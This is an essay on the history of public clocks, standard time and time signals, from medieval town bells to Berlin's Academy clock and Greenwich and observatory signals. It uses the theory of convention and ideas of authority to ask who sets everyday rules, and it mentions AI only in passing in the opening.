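# How Public Clocks, Standard Time and Uniform Measures Changed Who Sets Everyday Rules, and What That Shows About AI

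## What it means to set an everyday rule

Public clocks, standard time and uniform weights and measures are shared references that people use to settle ordinary questions, such as when a shift ends, when a contract expires or how much grain is in a sack. Between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, churches, towns, observatories, railway companies and national governments supplied these references. A change in who supplied them also changed who could settle disputes. This history is relevant to AI because a few companies now build systems that advise, rank and decide for very many people.

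Noon is the simplest case. Before clocks, nobody had to decide when it was noon, because noon was the moment when the sun stood highest at a given place. By the middle of the nineteenth century, several versions of noon were in use at once. Untapped Cities' *The Day That New York Had Two Noons* (2020) quotes a history of Grand Central Terminal in which Sam Roberts imagines a passenger travelling from Portland, Maine, to Buffalo, New York. On arrival, the passenger's watch, still on Portland time, reads 12:15. A friend on the platform has 11:40, which is Buffalo time. The New York Central railway's clock reads 12:00 and the Lake Shore line's reads 11:25, although all four timepieces are working properly.

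### Solar, mean and standard time

The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree of longitude every four minutes. In the United States a degree is about 48 miles from east to west, according to *The Adoption of Standard Time* by the historian of timekeeping Bartky (1989). Portland is a little over eight and a half degrees east of Buffalo, which accounts for the 35 minutes between the traveller and the friend. New York City is almost four degrees west of Portland, a difference of 15 minutes. That explains the Central's clock, because the New York Central ran on New York City time, as the Newberry Library's *Standard Time and Solar Time, 1889* records.

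Solar time is time read from the sun at one place, as on a sundial. A steady clock and a sundial disagree for much of the year because the Earth's axis tilts and its orbit is not quite a circle. The sundial is some fourteen minutes behind the clock in February and some sixteen ahead in early November. This mattered little until mechanical clocks reached Europe in the thirteenth century. American Heritage's *They Didn't Know What Time It Was* explains that the even motion of these clocks forced people to invent mean time, which is solar time averaged over the year. When nineteenth-century Americans spoke of "local time", they meant this average, which a regulated clock kept for one town. So the local time that some of them later defended as "God's Time" was already a calculated average.

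Standard time is one mean time shared across a whole zone. The American railways introduced it on 18 November 1883, in zones an hour apart, and tied the eastern zone to the 75th meridian west of Greenwich, which runs very close to Philadelphia. Local time differs by four minutes for each degree of longitude. A New York Times report reprinted in History Matters' *The Times Reports on "the Day of Two Noons"* put Philadelphia's change at 36 seconds, which places the city seven or eight miles from the meridian. New York is about one degree east of the meridian, so its clocks had to lose about four minutes; the head of Western Union's time service stopped his master clock for 3 minutes and 58 seconds. Boston is about four degrees east, so its clocks had to lose sixteen minutes. Before the change, noon in Philadelphia was 12:04 in New York and 12:16 in Boston.

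An astronomer could convert any of these times into any other, but the people on the Buffalo platform had not agreed on which one to use.

### Convention, and a game between a town and a railway

A convention is a rule that people follow because others follow it, where another rule would have worked if everyone had followed that one instead. Driving on the right is the usual example. The American philosopher David Lewis defined the idea precisely in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his conditions. When a group of people repeatedly face the same situation, a regularity in their behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Each person must also prefer that everyone conform, provided at least all but one do. There must be an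 alternative regularity that each person would have preferred everyone to follow on the same condition. Finally, all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A small game shows how well this fits the case of clocks. A town and a railway each choose between the town's local time and railway time. In each cell, the first number is what the town gets and the second is what the railway gets.

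| | Railway uses local time | Railway uses railway time |
|---|---|---|
| **Town uses local time** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Town uses railway time** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the town and the railway keep different times, people miss trains and both get 0. If they keep the same time, both gain, but the one whose time is used gains more. Either agreement is stable, because whichever side changed alone would fall to 0. When both keep local time, the town would fall from 2 and the railway from 1, and when both keep railway time, those numbers are swapped. The payoffs in the table don't determine which agreement they reach.

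Which time becomes the common one depends on who can commit first. Suppose the railway prints its timetable in railway time and refuses to change it. The town now gets 1 if it follows and 0 if it doesn't, so it follows, though no one has ordered it to. The town could in principle do the same to the railway, and an earlier kind of carrier did adapt to the towns. Bartky notes that before 1840 English mail coaches carried timepieces adjusted to gain or lose time along the way, to match local time at each stop. But a railway with one timetable and dozens of towns cannot easily suit them all, and its superintendents found it simpler to use one station's time everywhere. The railway's refusal to change was therefore easier to believe than a single town's.

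The two sides could be fair to each other by agreeing to obey a single coin toss, which would give each an average of one and a half points. If each side instead chose at random on its own, with odds that leave neither able to gain by changing its choice alone, they would match only four times in nine and average two-thirds of a point each. That is less than the 1 point a side gets by giving way completely. The shared coin toss does better, but it requires a third party, or a habit of joint decision, to run the toss.

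The game doesn't quite fit Lewis's definition. The town and the railway don't have roughly the same preferences, since each ranks its own time first. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls cases like this, where interests partly conflict, "impure" coordination problems. The conflict matters for the history because even when another rule would have served as well, somebody usually had a stake in which rule was chosen.

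Two criticisms of Lewis also apply to time. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. He gave the example of an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. People who believed local mean time was God's own time were in much the same position. More recently, Cailin O'Connor has argued that conventionality comes in degrees, which seems right for clocks. A country could agree to call sunset twelve o'clock, but it was always more likely to put noon near the middle of the day and choose freely only among the times close to it.

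The zeros in the table are also doubtful. Bartky thinks reformers exaggerated the trouble that multiple times caused. Most passengers travelled short distances, people in the big cities found that trains already ran on their own city's time, and anyone in doubt could ask. If both sides get 1.5 instead of 0 when each keeps its own clock, neither has any reason to give way and the two times run side by side, as happened in many American towns. A railway's hold over a town's clocks depends on how much the town loses by disagreeing, which is a factual question with a different answer in each place.

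### Two kinds of authority

Civic authority is the recognised power of a town, church or state to set rules for people in a place. The Connecticut legislature used this power in 1881 when it made New York City's local time the state standard and required railways to display it in their stations. Infrastructural authority is the ability to determine what others do, without giving orders, by running or defining a shared system they depend on. The railway in the game has this authority, and an observatory that sells time signals to jewellers and city halls has it to some degree.

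In an 1879 report for the American Metrological Society, which campaigned for uniform standards, the astronomer and weather forecaster Cleveland Abbe wanted towns to give up local time. He expected the whole community to follow if the railway and telegraph companies moved first, because they "exert such an influence on our every day life". In Connecticut, by contrast, the legislature had the recognised power to set the rule, but the railways ran the trains, and those whose operations depended on Boston time did not comply with the statute.

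Setting an everyday rule is similar to, but distinct from, the sociological concept of infrastructural power. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, defines infrastructural power as the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. He contrasts it with despotic power, the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with other groups in society. A Chinese emperor had despotic power because he could have almost anyone within reach killed, but his infrastructural power was limited because he had trouble getting at people far away. A modern democracy cannot execute its critics, but it taxes most wages before workers receive them. Mann lists weights and measures, with coinage, among the techniques that built up infrastructural power, because they let people exchange goods under a state guarantee.

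Infrastructural power in this sense is a state's ability to carry out decisions it has already made. Anyone who runs a system that others need can have infrastructural authority, and they often make the decision themselves, since printing the timetable fixes the time. The United States had a good deal of infrastructural power in 1883 but no national law of civil time until 1918.

Mann concludes that hardly any technique of power belongs by nature to the state or to private groups. Writing began among the officials of Mesopotamian city-states, who used it to keep accounts, and later spread to traders and village priests whom no empire controlled. States have also taken over methods that private firms pioneered. Mann's picture of companies fits the history of standard time less well. He writes that General Motors rules the making of cars, not the territory around Detroit. A railway company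 likewise ruled only its trains, yet its time came to determine when people who never boarded a train opened their shops.

### Standards and infrastructure

A standard is a stated common reference, such as a unit, a clock time or a procedure, for setting or judging things and actions. Unlike a convention, it can exist without anyone following it. Charles Dowd's scheme of hour-wide time zones, published in 1870, was a standard even though railway managers rejected it in 1873. A convention can exist without being stated. In David Hume's example, which Lewis built on, two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke without saying anything about it. Standard time became powerful once it was both a stated reference and something people followed because everyone else did.

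Standards usually reach the people who use them through infrastructure, and the most influential account of that word comes from a study of software. For *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) spent three years visiting laboratories for which designers had built a shared computer system. It was meant for about 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny worm. Most of those interviewed liked the system, but most did not sign on to it. Star and Ruhleder concluded that a thing is infrastructure only in relation to what particular people do. Water pipes are in the background for a cook, for example, but a plumber works on them directly. Infrastructure embodies standards and grows on top of whatever is already installed. Newcomers learn to take it for granted, and people notice it mainly when it fails. Because "one person's standard is in fact another's chaos," it does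 not serve everyone equally.

Standard time in New York fits this closely. It used existing telegraph wires and timepieces already in jewellers' windows. Few people thought about them until the day of the change, when crowds gathered to watch the public clocks. The clocks stopped for four minutes and started again, and the crowds left disappointed.

*Now You See It* (2021) qualifies the point about failure by noting that a system keeps working because people constantly maintain and repair it, and that it is never invisible to them. James Hamblet, who stopped the Western Union clock, kept it adjusted to hundredths of a second and checked it by telegraph against Washington, Allegheny and Cambridge. Most people could forget about the time service because a few people maintained it, and those few were well placed to decide what the time would be.

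### Authority over belief, authority over conduct, and legitimacy

A public clock combines two kinds of authority that philosophers distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls an authority theoretical if it gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, and practical if it gives them a reason to act. An astronomer who reports the mean time at Boston is a theoretical authority and could be mistaken, which a better telescope might show. A city council that orders the bells set to a different time is a practical authority. The order may be foolish or exceed the council's powers, but it cannot be mistaken about the sun's position because it makes no claim about it.

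Within days of the 1883 change to standard time, a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a man was late. He was due between nine and ten in the morning and arrived at 10:01 by the old time, which was 9:45 by the new. A magistrate ruled that he was late, and a higher judge ruled that he was on time. They agreed on the astronomy but disagreed about which time applied.

Infrastructural authority does not fit neatly into this scheme. A railway company makes it easier or harder to act in a certain way, without asking its passengers to believe anything about the sun or giving the town an order. It is therefore easy to miss that this is authority, and hard to say whether anyone has accepted it.

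Legitimacy has two senses, which writers often blur. In the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, a power is legitimate if the people it governs accept it as rightful. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it really is rightful, and philosophers dispute whether that requires consent, good results or something else. A power can have either kind of legitimacy without the other, and people may comply with a power that has neither. A town that sets its clocks by the railway only to avoid missing trains has complied without accepting the railway's right to choose the hour. Widespread use of a standard is therefore weak evidence that people thought its makers were entitled to set it.

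To understand how a change of clock or measure affected authority, one has to know who set the rule before and after the change. One also has to know how the new setter prevailed, whether by statute, price, force or running a system too useful to ignore, and who agreed to it at the time. Agreement is the hardest to establish, because the people who merely went along left few records of why.

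## Town clocks and the power to announce the hour

In thirteenth-century European towns, people learned the time mainly from church bells. The bells marked the canonical hours, the Church's set times of prayer, from matins at about two in the morning to compline at about eight in the evening. People divided daylight into twelve hours and the night into twelve more, so a daytime hour was longer in summer than in winter. London has about sixteen and a half hours of daylight at midsummer and a little under eight at midwinter, so a daytime hour there lasted about 83 minutes in June and 39 in December.

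For *History of the Hour*, first published in German in 1992, the German historian Gerhard Dohrn-van Rossum searched town archives across Europe to find out how people had kept time. According to a long review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, he found that monks cared about the order of services from a fixed starting point, not how long each one lasted.

Lay people also used the same church bells to signal the city's own rules. At Cornhill in London, according to a London Review of Books review of Gillian Adler and Paul Strohm's book on medieval time, traders had to stop selling after vespers, at about six in the evening, when the bell of St Thomas of Acon rang. The taverns closed and the curfew began at compline, when the bells of St Martin's Le Grand rang.

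Towns also rang their own bells to open markets, shut the gates, call assemblies, greet visiting dignitaries, and start and stop work. Dohrn-van Rossum studied the practice closely in Tournai, Treviso and Venice. By the early fourteenth century, towns had so many bells that councils wrote longer and longer regulations to keep people from confusing them. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review compares the overlapping bells to radio stations jamming one another. Each bell signalled one instruction to one group, and a new instruction needed a new bell or a new way of ringing an old one.

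### One signal in place of many

A mechanical clock runs on a falling weight, which would speed up as it fell if nothing held it back. In the escapement, a swinging bar repeatedly catches and releases the teeth of a wheel. This lowers the weight in small, regular steps, so the clock can count hours of equal length. In 1271 the scholar Robertus Anglicus complained that clockmakers could not quite make such a clock work. Someone succeeded soon afterwards, but nobody knows who. In the 1330s clocks that struck the right number of blows at each hour caused a sensation.

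Many early clocks had no dial, and listeners only had to count the strokes of a bell to know the hour. Hotson (2024), in *The mechanical clock*, traces the English word "clock" to a late Latin word for a bell.

The striking clock was useful to a government because it marked only the hour. A council could put instructions once given by bell into written rules, such as one allowing strangers to buy at the market from ten. It could then change a rule without touching the clock, and add a rule for another group without adding another sound. People could also plan around a ten o'clock rule, because at nine they knew they had an hour to wait.

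The town still had to decide how to count the hours. Dohrn-van Rossum describes three systems of equal hours that came into use at about the same time. Italian towns counted twenty-four hours from one nightfall to the next, so if night fell at six in the evening, nine in the morning was the fifteenth hour. Nuremberg counted the hours of day and night separately, with eight to sixteen in each depending on the season. Others counted twelve hours from midnight and twelve from noon, as most of the world does now. Any of these systems would have worked, so the choice was a convention in the sense of the previous section, and a town could make it alone because its clock did not have to match any other town's.

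*Writing the clock* (2003), an article on the clock as a literary image, explains that early town clocks were neither very accurate nor very reliable, but won a reputation for perfect regularity because everything before them had been worse. Keepers corrected them with an astrolabe, a brass instrument for reading the time from the height of the sun or a star. Most English parish churches carried a sundial, so on a bright day anyone could roughly check the clock against the sun at noon. Town clocks therefore had fairly high checkability, meaning how far ordinary people can find out for themselves whether the reference they are given is right.

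### How the clocks spread

Dohrn-van Rossum collected nearly five hundred records of first clocks in identifiable places between 1300 and 1450. Public clocks appeared in northern Italy early in the fourteenth century and spread unevenly for about two generations. Their numbers rose sharply in the 1370s, and by 1400 any city that cared about its standing expected to have one.

The economists Boerner and Severgnini (2019) give a more modest picture in *Time for Growth* because they count small towns as well as leading ones. By 1450, 182 of the 931 cities in their population data had a clock, about one in five. Ten of 11 cities in Switzerland had one, as did 14 of 33 in Belgium, but only eight of 262 in Spain. Dohrn-van Rossum's description fits the ambitious towns of Italy, Switzerland and the Low Countries better than it fits Europe as a whole.

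Skill was scarcer than money, so cost does not explain the gaps very well. Boerner and Severgnini cite the account books of Duisburg, a small German town, which paid 10 gulden for its first clock in 1401 and 60 gulden for work on the church tower's roof that same year. Upkeep was 2 gulden a year, and an overhaul every few years cost about as much as the clock. Most clockmakers were smiths and locksmiths, though some of the most famous were astronomers and physicians. The few who could build a tower clock travelled from one commission to the next.

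### Le Goff's merchants

The best-known account of how these changes affected authority is a 1960 essay by the French medievalist Jacques Le Goff that contrasts the Church's time with the merchant's. Le Goff ranked the conflict between the two among the major events in the mental history of the age. Perez Alvarez (2015) notes in *The role of the mechanical clock in medieval science* that historians have widely accepted his account, and the exam-preparation site Estratégia Vestibulares uses the passage in a question for Brazilian students.

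According to this argument, church bells set the rhythm of daily life until the early fourteenth century. Merchants made their money from journeys, deadlines and credit, so they needed a time that they could measure and manage. This conflicted with the Church's teaching that time belonged to God and that a lender who charged interest was selling something that was not his. The merchants, who were becoming the leading people in the towns, therefore wanted clocks, and with them they took control of public time from the clergy.

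The claim about church bells is roughly right, but it leaves out the many bells that towns already rang for themselves. Clocks replaced a mixture of church and town signals that lay officials had long used.

The claim that merchants needed hourly time is weaker than it looks. Merchants adopted the new hours early, but Dohrn-van Rossum found no sign that they were ahead of everyone else. Notaries and chroniclers, whose records show when people began to date events by the hour, gave the hour only occasionally for a long time after the clocks arrived. Merchants and the Church did quarrel over interest, but interest builds up over weeks and months. English rents and debts commonly fell due on the four quarter days, such as Michaelmas and Christmas, which people could track with a calendar. A merchant could disagree with the Church about who owned time without needing a clock that struck the hours.

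Dohrn-van Rossum's evidence counts most strongly against the idea that merchants introduced the clocks. In some places a king or prince insisted on a clock and the merchants resisted because they did not want to pay for it. More often, a city wanted one because its neighbours had one. The Silesian town of Schweidnitz asked a clockmaker in 1370 for a clock "equal to the one in Breslau or better". Lucca envied Pisa's clock, and Padua wanted one as good as Treviso's. In the early fifteenth century governments began to require clocks by decree. However, Dohrn-van Rossum rejects as legend the famous story that Charles V of France made the new hours compulsory.

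This evidence also has limits. A contract with a clockmaker naturally describes the clock the buyers want to match, and an account book records what a town paid but seldom why. A council of merchants might have had commercial reasons that it never wrote down. Still, the claim that merchants drove the change needs some trace in the records, and Dohrn-van Rossum found none in a great many archives.

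Le Goff's account also doesn't fit how the clergy behaved. Church institutions took up clocks as readily as anyone and sometimes sooner, and The Wilson Quarterly's notice of the book also stresses that churchmen gladly promoted the new time. Hotson and Perez Alvarez both suggest origins for the clock that don't involve merchants. Hotson thinks the earliest clocks served to wake monks for prayer at night, in winters cold enough to freeze a water clock. Perez Alvarez thinks the clock probably began as a scientific instrument, built to drive a model of the universe.

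A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review values Le Goff's distinction mainly for prompting this research, which seems fair. Adler and Strohm also reject any sharp break between the liturgy and the clock. Their reviewer in the London Review of Books partly agrees, but is reluctant to give up Le Goff's view that people who tried to measure time precisely were often trying to govern others. The town of Aire-sur-la-Lys, for instance, built a belfry in 1355 to ring the cloth workers' hours. The idea of a sharp break survives in popular writing. In 2026 the independent history writer Zaidi wrote that town governments "wrested the control of time away from ecclesiastical institutions".

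### What councils did with the hour

Prestige may explain why towns bought clocks, but it doesn't explain how they used them. Dohrn-van Rossum found that rules by the hour became especially common in four areas between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, for different reasons in each.

City councils, courts and guilds had more business than before, and the people they needed had other jobs, so they used fixed hours to gather everyone at the same time.

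Towns used clock hours to control who could buy first at market. Before clocks, a market typically opened at sunrise and closed at noon. With a clock, a council could shorten the market and divide it into periods, with one for townspeople buying for their own kitchens, a later one for retailers and another for wholesalers. Some towns also separated locals from foreigners, or one religious group from another. Boerner and Severgnini explain that towns wanted to prevent hoarding and speculation. The clock made the division precise, but the council chose the order, and traders admitted last could buy only what the others had left.

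Schools and universities had defined a course by the books a student was to master. Once they scheduled teaching by the hour, they could fit several subjects into a day, show each subject's importance by the time they gave it, and work out what to pay the teacher. Nothaft (2019), in *Feuerwerkbuch (mid 15th century)*, dates such rules in the statutes of town schools to the mid-fifteenth century.

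Church authorities, first Protestant and then Catholic, used the hour to regulate the length of services, baptisms, weddings, funerals and above all sermons. They wanted to restrain preachers who got carried away with doctrine, and to spare listeners who had limited patience and work to do. The rules set a maximum length, except for the sermons that popes ordered for the conversion of Jews, which had a minimum.

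In most of these cases, time stood in for something else. A church that worried about wild doctrine wanted better sermons, and a school wanted its pupils to learn. But enforcing a rule that sermons must be sound takes a judge who knows theology, and the preacher can dispute the verdict. If the rule is that sermons must end within the hour, the whole congregation can check it with an hourglass, which spread at about the same time as the clock. Violations are also easy to compare, since running over by half an hour is plainly worse than running over by five minutes. Dohrn-van Rossum argues that this ease of enforcement was a main reason rules by the hour spread. People could accept them as fairer and had less to argue about, even though a dull fifty-minute sermon complied and a fine seventy-minute one did not.

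He supports the point by comparing courts with science. Courts eagerly took up the new measurement to grade degrees of torture, while science made little use of mechanical timekeeping until the seventeenth century. If people had valued clocks chiefly for their precision, one would expect science to have adopted them first.

### Did clocks make towns grow?

Better coordination ought to have made towns richer, and Boerner and Severgnini tried to measure whether it did. They compared cities that had a clock by 1450 with other European cities, using population figures for ten dates between 1000 and 1850. Their basic method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more the early adopters grew than the others over the same period. This removes the effects of lasting differences between cities and of shocks common to all of them.

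Cities that were about to grow may still have been more likely to buy clocks. To account for this, the researchers used solar eclipses. They reasoned that places that saw several eclipses before 1283 became more curious about the sky, acquired astrolabes and people who could make them, and so were more likely to build clocks. Since a city's wealth cannot cause an eclipse, any extra growth in the eclipse zones should come from the clocks. They conclude that early adopters grew by about 30 percentage points more between 1500 and 1700.

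The detailed results give less support to the idea that clocks caused growth. When printing presses are also taken into account, early adopters grew roughly 19 per cent more than other cities between 1500 and 1700, but almost none of that advantage appeared before 1600, and by 1800 it was too small to distinguish from zero. In the version of the basic comparison with the most controls, early adopters were already about 57 per cent ahead in 1300, when hardly any city had a clock, and 58 per cent ahead in 1700, so clocks cannot have caused the lead that already existed.

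The eclipse method gives results that are hard to believe. With controls for geography, it implies that clocks made cities about nine times larger than they would otherwise have been. Also controlling for each city's population in 1200 reduces the estimate to about three times in 1500, with a very wide margin of error, and the effect for 1700 is no longer statistically significant. Eclipse paths cross whole regions, and Boerner and Severgnini acknowledge that the paths may by chance have crossed busy areas such as northern Italy and the Netherlands. They reweighted the cities to allow for this and still found an effect. But a region with many astronomers may have prospered for reasons other than its clocks.

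Population is also a doubtful measure of prosperity in these centuries, because plague could kill a large part of a town and leave the survivors better paid. The study is most useful for dating the gains, which even its own estimates put a century or more after the clocks. That fits Dohrn-van Rossum's finding that towns did not buy clocks to get rich.

### Who ruled the clock

*La « relotge » de Montpellier, temps, identité et technique (1396-1500)* (Girard, 2019) argues that the Church had a monopoly on announcing the hours in Montpellier, in the south of France, until 1396. That year the consuls, the elected magistrates who ran the town, introduced the ringing of equal hours. In 1398 they had a bell cast for the purpose and hung it in the tower of the church of Notre-Dame des Tables, where a man rang it by hand. The town bought a mechanical clock only in about 1410, more than a decade after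 the consuls had begun announcing the hours. It did so because the hand-ringing had proved unreliable, but the new machine worked badly for years.

The change may have been more gradual than even the date of 1396 suggests. Girard found that in 1370 and 1371 the town paid two tower guards at the same church to sound the hours, though the accounts don't record which kind of hours. The magistrates may have been paying for the Church's signal a generation before they replaced it.

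Girard also gives Le Goff some support. Merchants dominated Montpellier's government, and they defended the cost of the clock partly because they hoped it would revive the town's failing trade. They also appealed to the common good and to the standing of a "good town" of France, and the king supported the expense. In Montpellier, at least, merchants came to see the clock as theirs, but this was after the boom of the 1370s, when the town's best commercial years were over.

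Control of the bells mattered enough that opponents took it away. After a revolt in 1379, the duke of Anjou punished Montpellier by confiscating the bells of the consulate and of Notre-Dame. In 1568 Protestant rebels wrecked nearly all of the town's churches and destroyed its bells, which had once numbered more than a hundred. According to a town chronicle, they left only the clock's bell and the consuls' own.

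A council could still set the hour only within earshot of its bell. Dohrn-van Rossum concludes that until the early nineteenth century, living by the clock meant little more than living under a town government. Within towns, factory clocks and private watches had begun to compete with the public clock in the eighteenth century. The public clock also needed someone to run it. *Dives and Pauper*, a fifteenth-century devotional treatise, observes that townspeople ruled themselves by the clock, but that strictly speaking "a man ruleth the clock". In Duisburg that man was the church sexton, and the town paid his wage.

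## When astronomers took over the correct time

Town clocks were fairly easy to check as long as their keepers and critics both went by the sun. Between 1780 and the 1820s, several European cities gave the job of setting the correct time to astronomers, who determined it from the stars. *Clock Watchers and Stargazers* (Sauter 2003) traces this change in Berlin through church, police and academy archives.

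### One church clock for the whole city

In 1679 Frederick William, the elector who ruled Brandenburg, ordered the magistrates to set all of Berlin's clocks by the one in the Domkirche, the church beside his palace. The bells were ringing at different times, and people had complained that they didn't know which clock to follow. Most of the clocks had no minute hand, but anyone within earshot of two churches could hear the difference.

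A contract of 1711 required the clock setter at Berlin's Domkirche to set its clock every day by the sundial, or in foggy weather by the clock that governed the royal clocks. Any Berliner could repeat the sundial check on a clear day, but in fog they had to trust the court.

Pocket watches became cheaper and better during the eighteenth century, and their owners could compare clocks to the minute. In 1776 the clockmaker Carl Ludewig Buschberg, who looked after the town hall clocks, wrote to the Domkirche's governing body that people in the street were blaming him for the church's clock, which another man set. Buschberg wanted the other man's job and got it two years later, so the letter is poor evidence of how often people complained, but it does suggest he expected church officials to care. Sauter thinks the people who checked clocks in public by this time were mostly prosperous men, since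 they had the watches and the leisure, but admits the evidence is slim.

### The clock with too many hands

In October 1787 the Berlin Academy of Sciences put a clock in the window above its main entrance on Unter den Linden. Its maker, Christian Moellinger, had designed the original version for astronomers, and it showed both mean time and solar time, which Berliners called "true time". Sauter describes two pairs of hands, one for each time. *Christian Möllinger, Alte Akademieuhr, 1787, Inv. Nr. K/G-0001*, Kiesant's entry in the catalogue of the Academy's successor, lists one hour hand, two minute hands and a second hand. People couldn't tell which minute hand to follow. Within about four weeks the Academy gave in to the complaints and took two hands off the street dial, over the protests of Moellinger, who feared for his reputation. The street dial then showed only solar time, while the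 dial facing indoors kept all four hands for the experts.

The Academy also wanted the churches to follow its clock. On 3 November the police, who had broad responsibility for public order, proposed to put the city on mean time, give Buschberg charge of every public clock except the Academy's, and remove the sundials from public clocks. The Lutheran churches objected because Buschberg worked for the Calvinists. They accepted the Academy's clock as a standard but kept the right to hire their own clock setters, and the city stayed on solar time.

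Complaints about the clock continued for more than twenty years, partly because it ran so steadily. The interval from one solar noon to the next varies, and in late December it is about 30 seconds longer than 24 hours. Moellinger's contract required him to set the clock once a week. If he set even a perfect clock by the sun one Monday in late December, it would be about three and a half minutes ahead of the sundial by the next Monday. Older church clocks drifted more than that, but nobody expected much of them and their keepers reset them daily.

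Sauter gives a different explanation, which is probably mistaken. He says that Berlin's solar hours were twelfths of the daylight and so were longer in summer. A December hour would then have lasted about 38 minutes, and the Academy's clock would have been wrong by hours before evening. Kiesant describes a single hour hand shared by two minute hands, which only makes sense if the two times were always within about a quarter of an hour of each other.

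In 1793 the Academy put a sundial on the building beneath the clock, which made things worse. When the Academy passed on more complaints in 1801, Moellinger replied that the sundial let people notice the smallest difference between the two, and that the crowds who came to check their watches raised dust that fouled the gears.

In 1804 he proposed a clock tower that more people could see. The magistrates sent his plan to the Academy's mathematicians, who answered that the public's idea of time was at fault. They wrote that as long as people wanted an hour to be longer on one day than on another, clocks would have to "function irregularly in order to run accurately". They recommended mean time, a master clock high above the city centre, and a flag or cannon to signal noon. They thought the existing Academy clock was unsuitable as the master because it hung too low and had no chimes. The king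 found the project too expensive.

In 1810 the magistrates made the Academy clock the master clock anyway and put the city on mean time. Kiesant records that private clocks were supposed to follow it too, and that the Academy clock remained Berlin's only master clock until 1872. On 1 January 1811 Moellinger announced in a newspaper that he had added a gilded pointer, which dropped at the last second of each hour.

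Sauter writes that the Academy quietly removed the sundial in 1811. But according to the encyclopaedia he quotes on the removal, in a volume printed in 1832, the sundial came down only a couple of years before that, for unknown reasons. If the encyclopaedia is right, Berliners could compare the master clock with the sun for nearly two decades after the order.

Other cities made similar changes. Sauter lists master clocks in Geneva in 1780, London in 1792 and Paris in 1816, and Vienna followed in 1823. The date for Paris is uncertain, since *Urban temporal infrastructures in nineteenth-century Paris* (Dikeç, 2025) puts its change to mean time in 1826. Even after the change, a cannon at the Palais-Royal kept firing at solar noon.

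### What the clock-watchers lost

Sauter concludes that Berliners could not become subject to the clock until they had lost the power to correct it. His argument has five steps:

1. Until 1810 the correct time in Berlin was solar time, which anyone with a sundial and a clear sky could find.
2. A passer-by could therefore show that a public clock was wrong, and the people in charge of it had to answer.
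3. Astronomers found mean time from the stars, using instruments and calculations that few other people had or understood.
4. The city then made the astronomers' time the only official time and removed the sundial.
5. After that, a Berliner who disagreed with the Academy clock had no grounds for saying that the clock was wrong.

If this is right, Berlin had clock discipline before factories or railways mattered there, so neither created it, although E. P. Thompson argued that factories did.

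The third step is the weakest, and much of the evidence against it comes from Sauter. Astronomers across Germany published calendars with tables that let readers work out both solar and mean time from the sun. In early November, for example, a sundial is sixteen minutes ahead, so when it shows noon, a clock on mean time should read 11:44. A Berliner with the table and a sundial could still detect an error of several minutes in the Academy clock. The Academy had a monopoly on calendars in Prussia, so the table was often the Academy's own, but a Leipzig publisher had issued solar tables for the whole of Germany in 1791. Checking was still possible, though it had become harder and most people now had to trust somebody's table to do it.

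Berliners had demanded better clocks since the 1670s, and the magistrates acted only after decades of complaint, but this demand for accuracy didn't amount to consent to a new definition of accuracy. The people outside the Academy wanted a clock that agreed with the sun, and officials decided that it didn't have to.

The mathematicians' better defence was that solar time is itself irregular. A sundial was accurate enough to check a church clock that lost ten minutes a day. But without a correction table it was misleading about a clock that kept time to within seconds, because some of the differences came from the sun. Moellinger's critics could therefore read solar time correctly and still be wrong that his clock was faulty.

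Still, astronomy couldn't show that a city ought to use mean time. Whether to put up with clocks that needed constant attention was a question of convention, and a baker who started work at dawn might have answered it differently from an astronomer. The 1810 order settled both that question and the factual one of whose measurements to rely on. Berliners had good reason to defer to the Academy on the measurements, but they had as much standing as anyone to decide which time the city should use, and nothing in Sauter's account suggests that the magistrates asked them.

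### Time by ball, wire and handbag

An observatory's time was of little use to a city until someone brought it to the local clocks. On Sunday mornings in Berlin, a clockmaker copied the astronomers' time onto a precision watch, then set the Academy clock and the other public clocks from it. In Paris, clockmakers could collect the time from the Observatory on Tuesdays and Fridays between one and three.

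The Royal Observatory at Greenwich dropped a red ball down a mast at one o'clock each day so that ships on the Thames could set their chronometers. Telegraph companies then made it possible to drop a ball by wire, and the Electric Telegraph Company set one up in Liverpool with George Airy, the Astronomer Royal. *In Pursuit of Accurate Timekeeping*, a study of the Liverpool signals, reports that work on that ball produced one of the main techniques for measuring the accuracy of the Greenwich signal. The Post Office later took over distribution. According to *Time Distribution in the British Post Office*, Greenwich signalled the Central Telegraph Office at ten and at one, and that office passed the time to other telegraph offices, Big Ben, railway termini and businesses that paid for a connection.

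American observatories sold the time directly. The Harvard observatory at first gave it to Boston companies for free, but between 1872 and 1892 it made about $2,400 a year from the service, according to The Harvard Crimson's *On Harvard Time*. Samuel Langley, director of the Allegheny Observatory near Pittsburgh, worked out the time from stars crossing the meridian and began sending it out in 1869. Pennsylvania Heritage's *Allegheny Observatory* puts subscribers' total payments at more than $3,000 a year.

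Competition sometimes left the correct time unclear. *Selling the True Time* (Bartky, 2000) notes that mid-century Boston had three authoritative times, which differed by seconds and minutes. Bartky finds that the US Naval Observatory's noon signal had become the country's dominant time source by the First World War. Western Union carried this "free" signal every day to thousands of self-winding, self-correcting clocks, according to PSW Science's *The 2,130th Meeting of the Society*, an announcement of a lecture by Bartky. Observatories that charged for their time must have found it hard to compete.

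London had an accurate source of time but bad public clocks. Greenwich time became legal time throughout Britain in 1880, but The Junket, an online magazine, points out that the public could see it in only a few places. The Post Office charged up to £42 a year for its time signal, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Changing Times*, which summarises research by the historian Hannah Gay. From 1836, a member of the Belville family regularly checked a watch against the Observatory's clock at Greenwich and carried it round to paying clients. BBC's *The woman who sold time* (2024) reports that the business had more than 200 subscribers by 1856. Ruth Belville, the last of the family to do the job, carried on until 1940.

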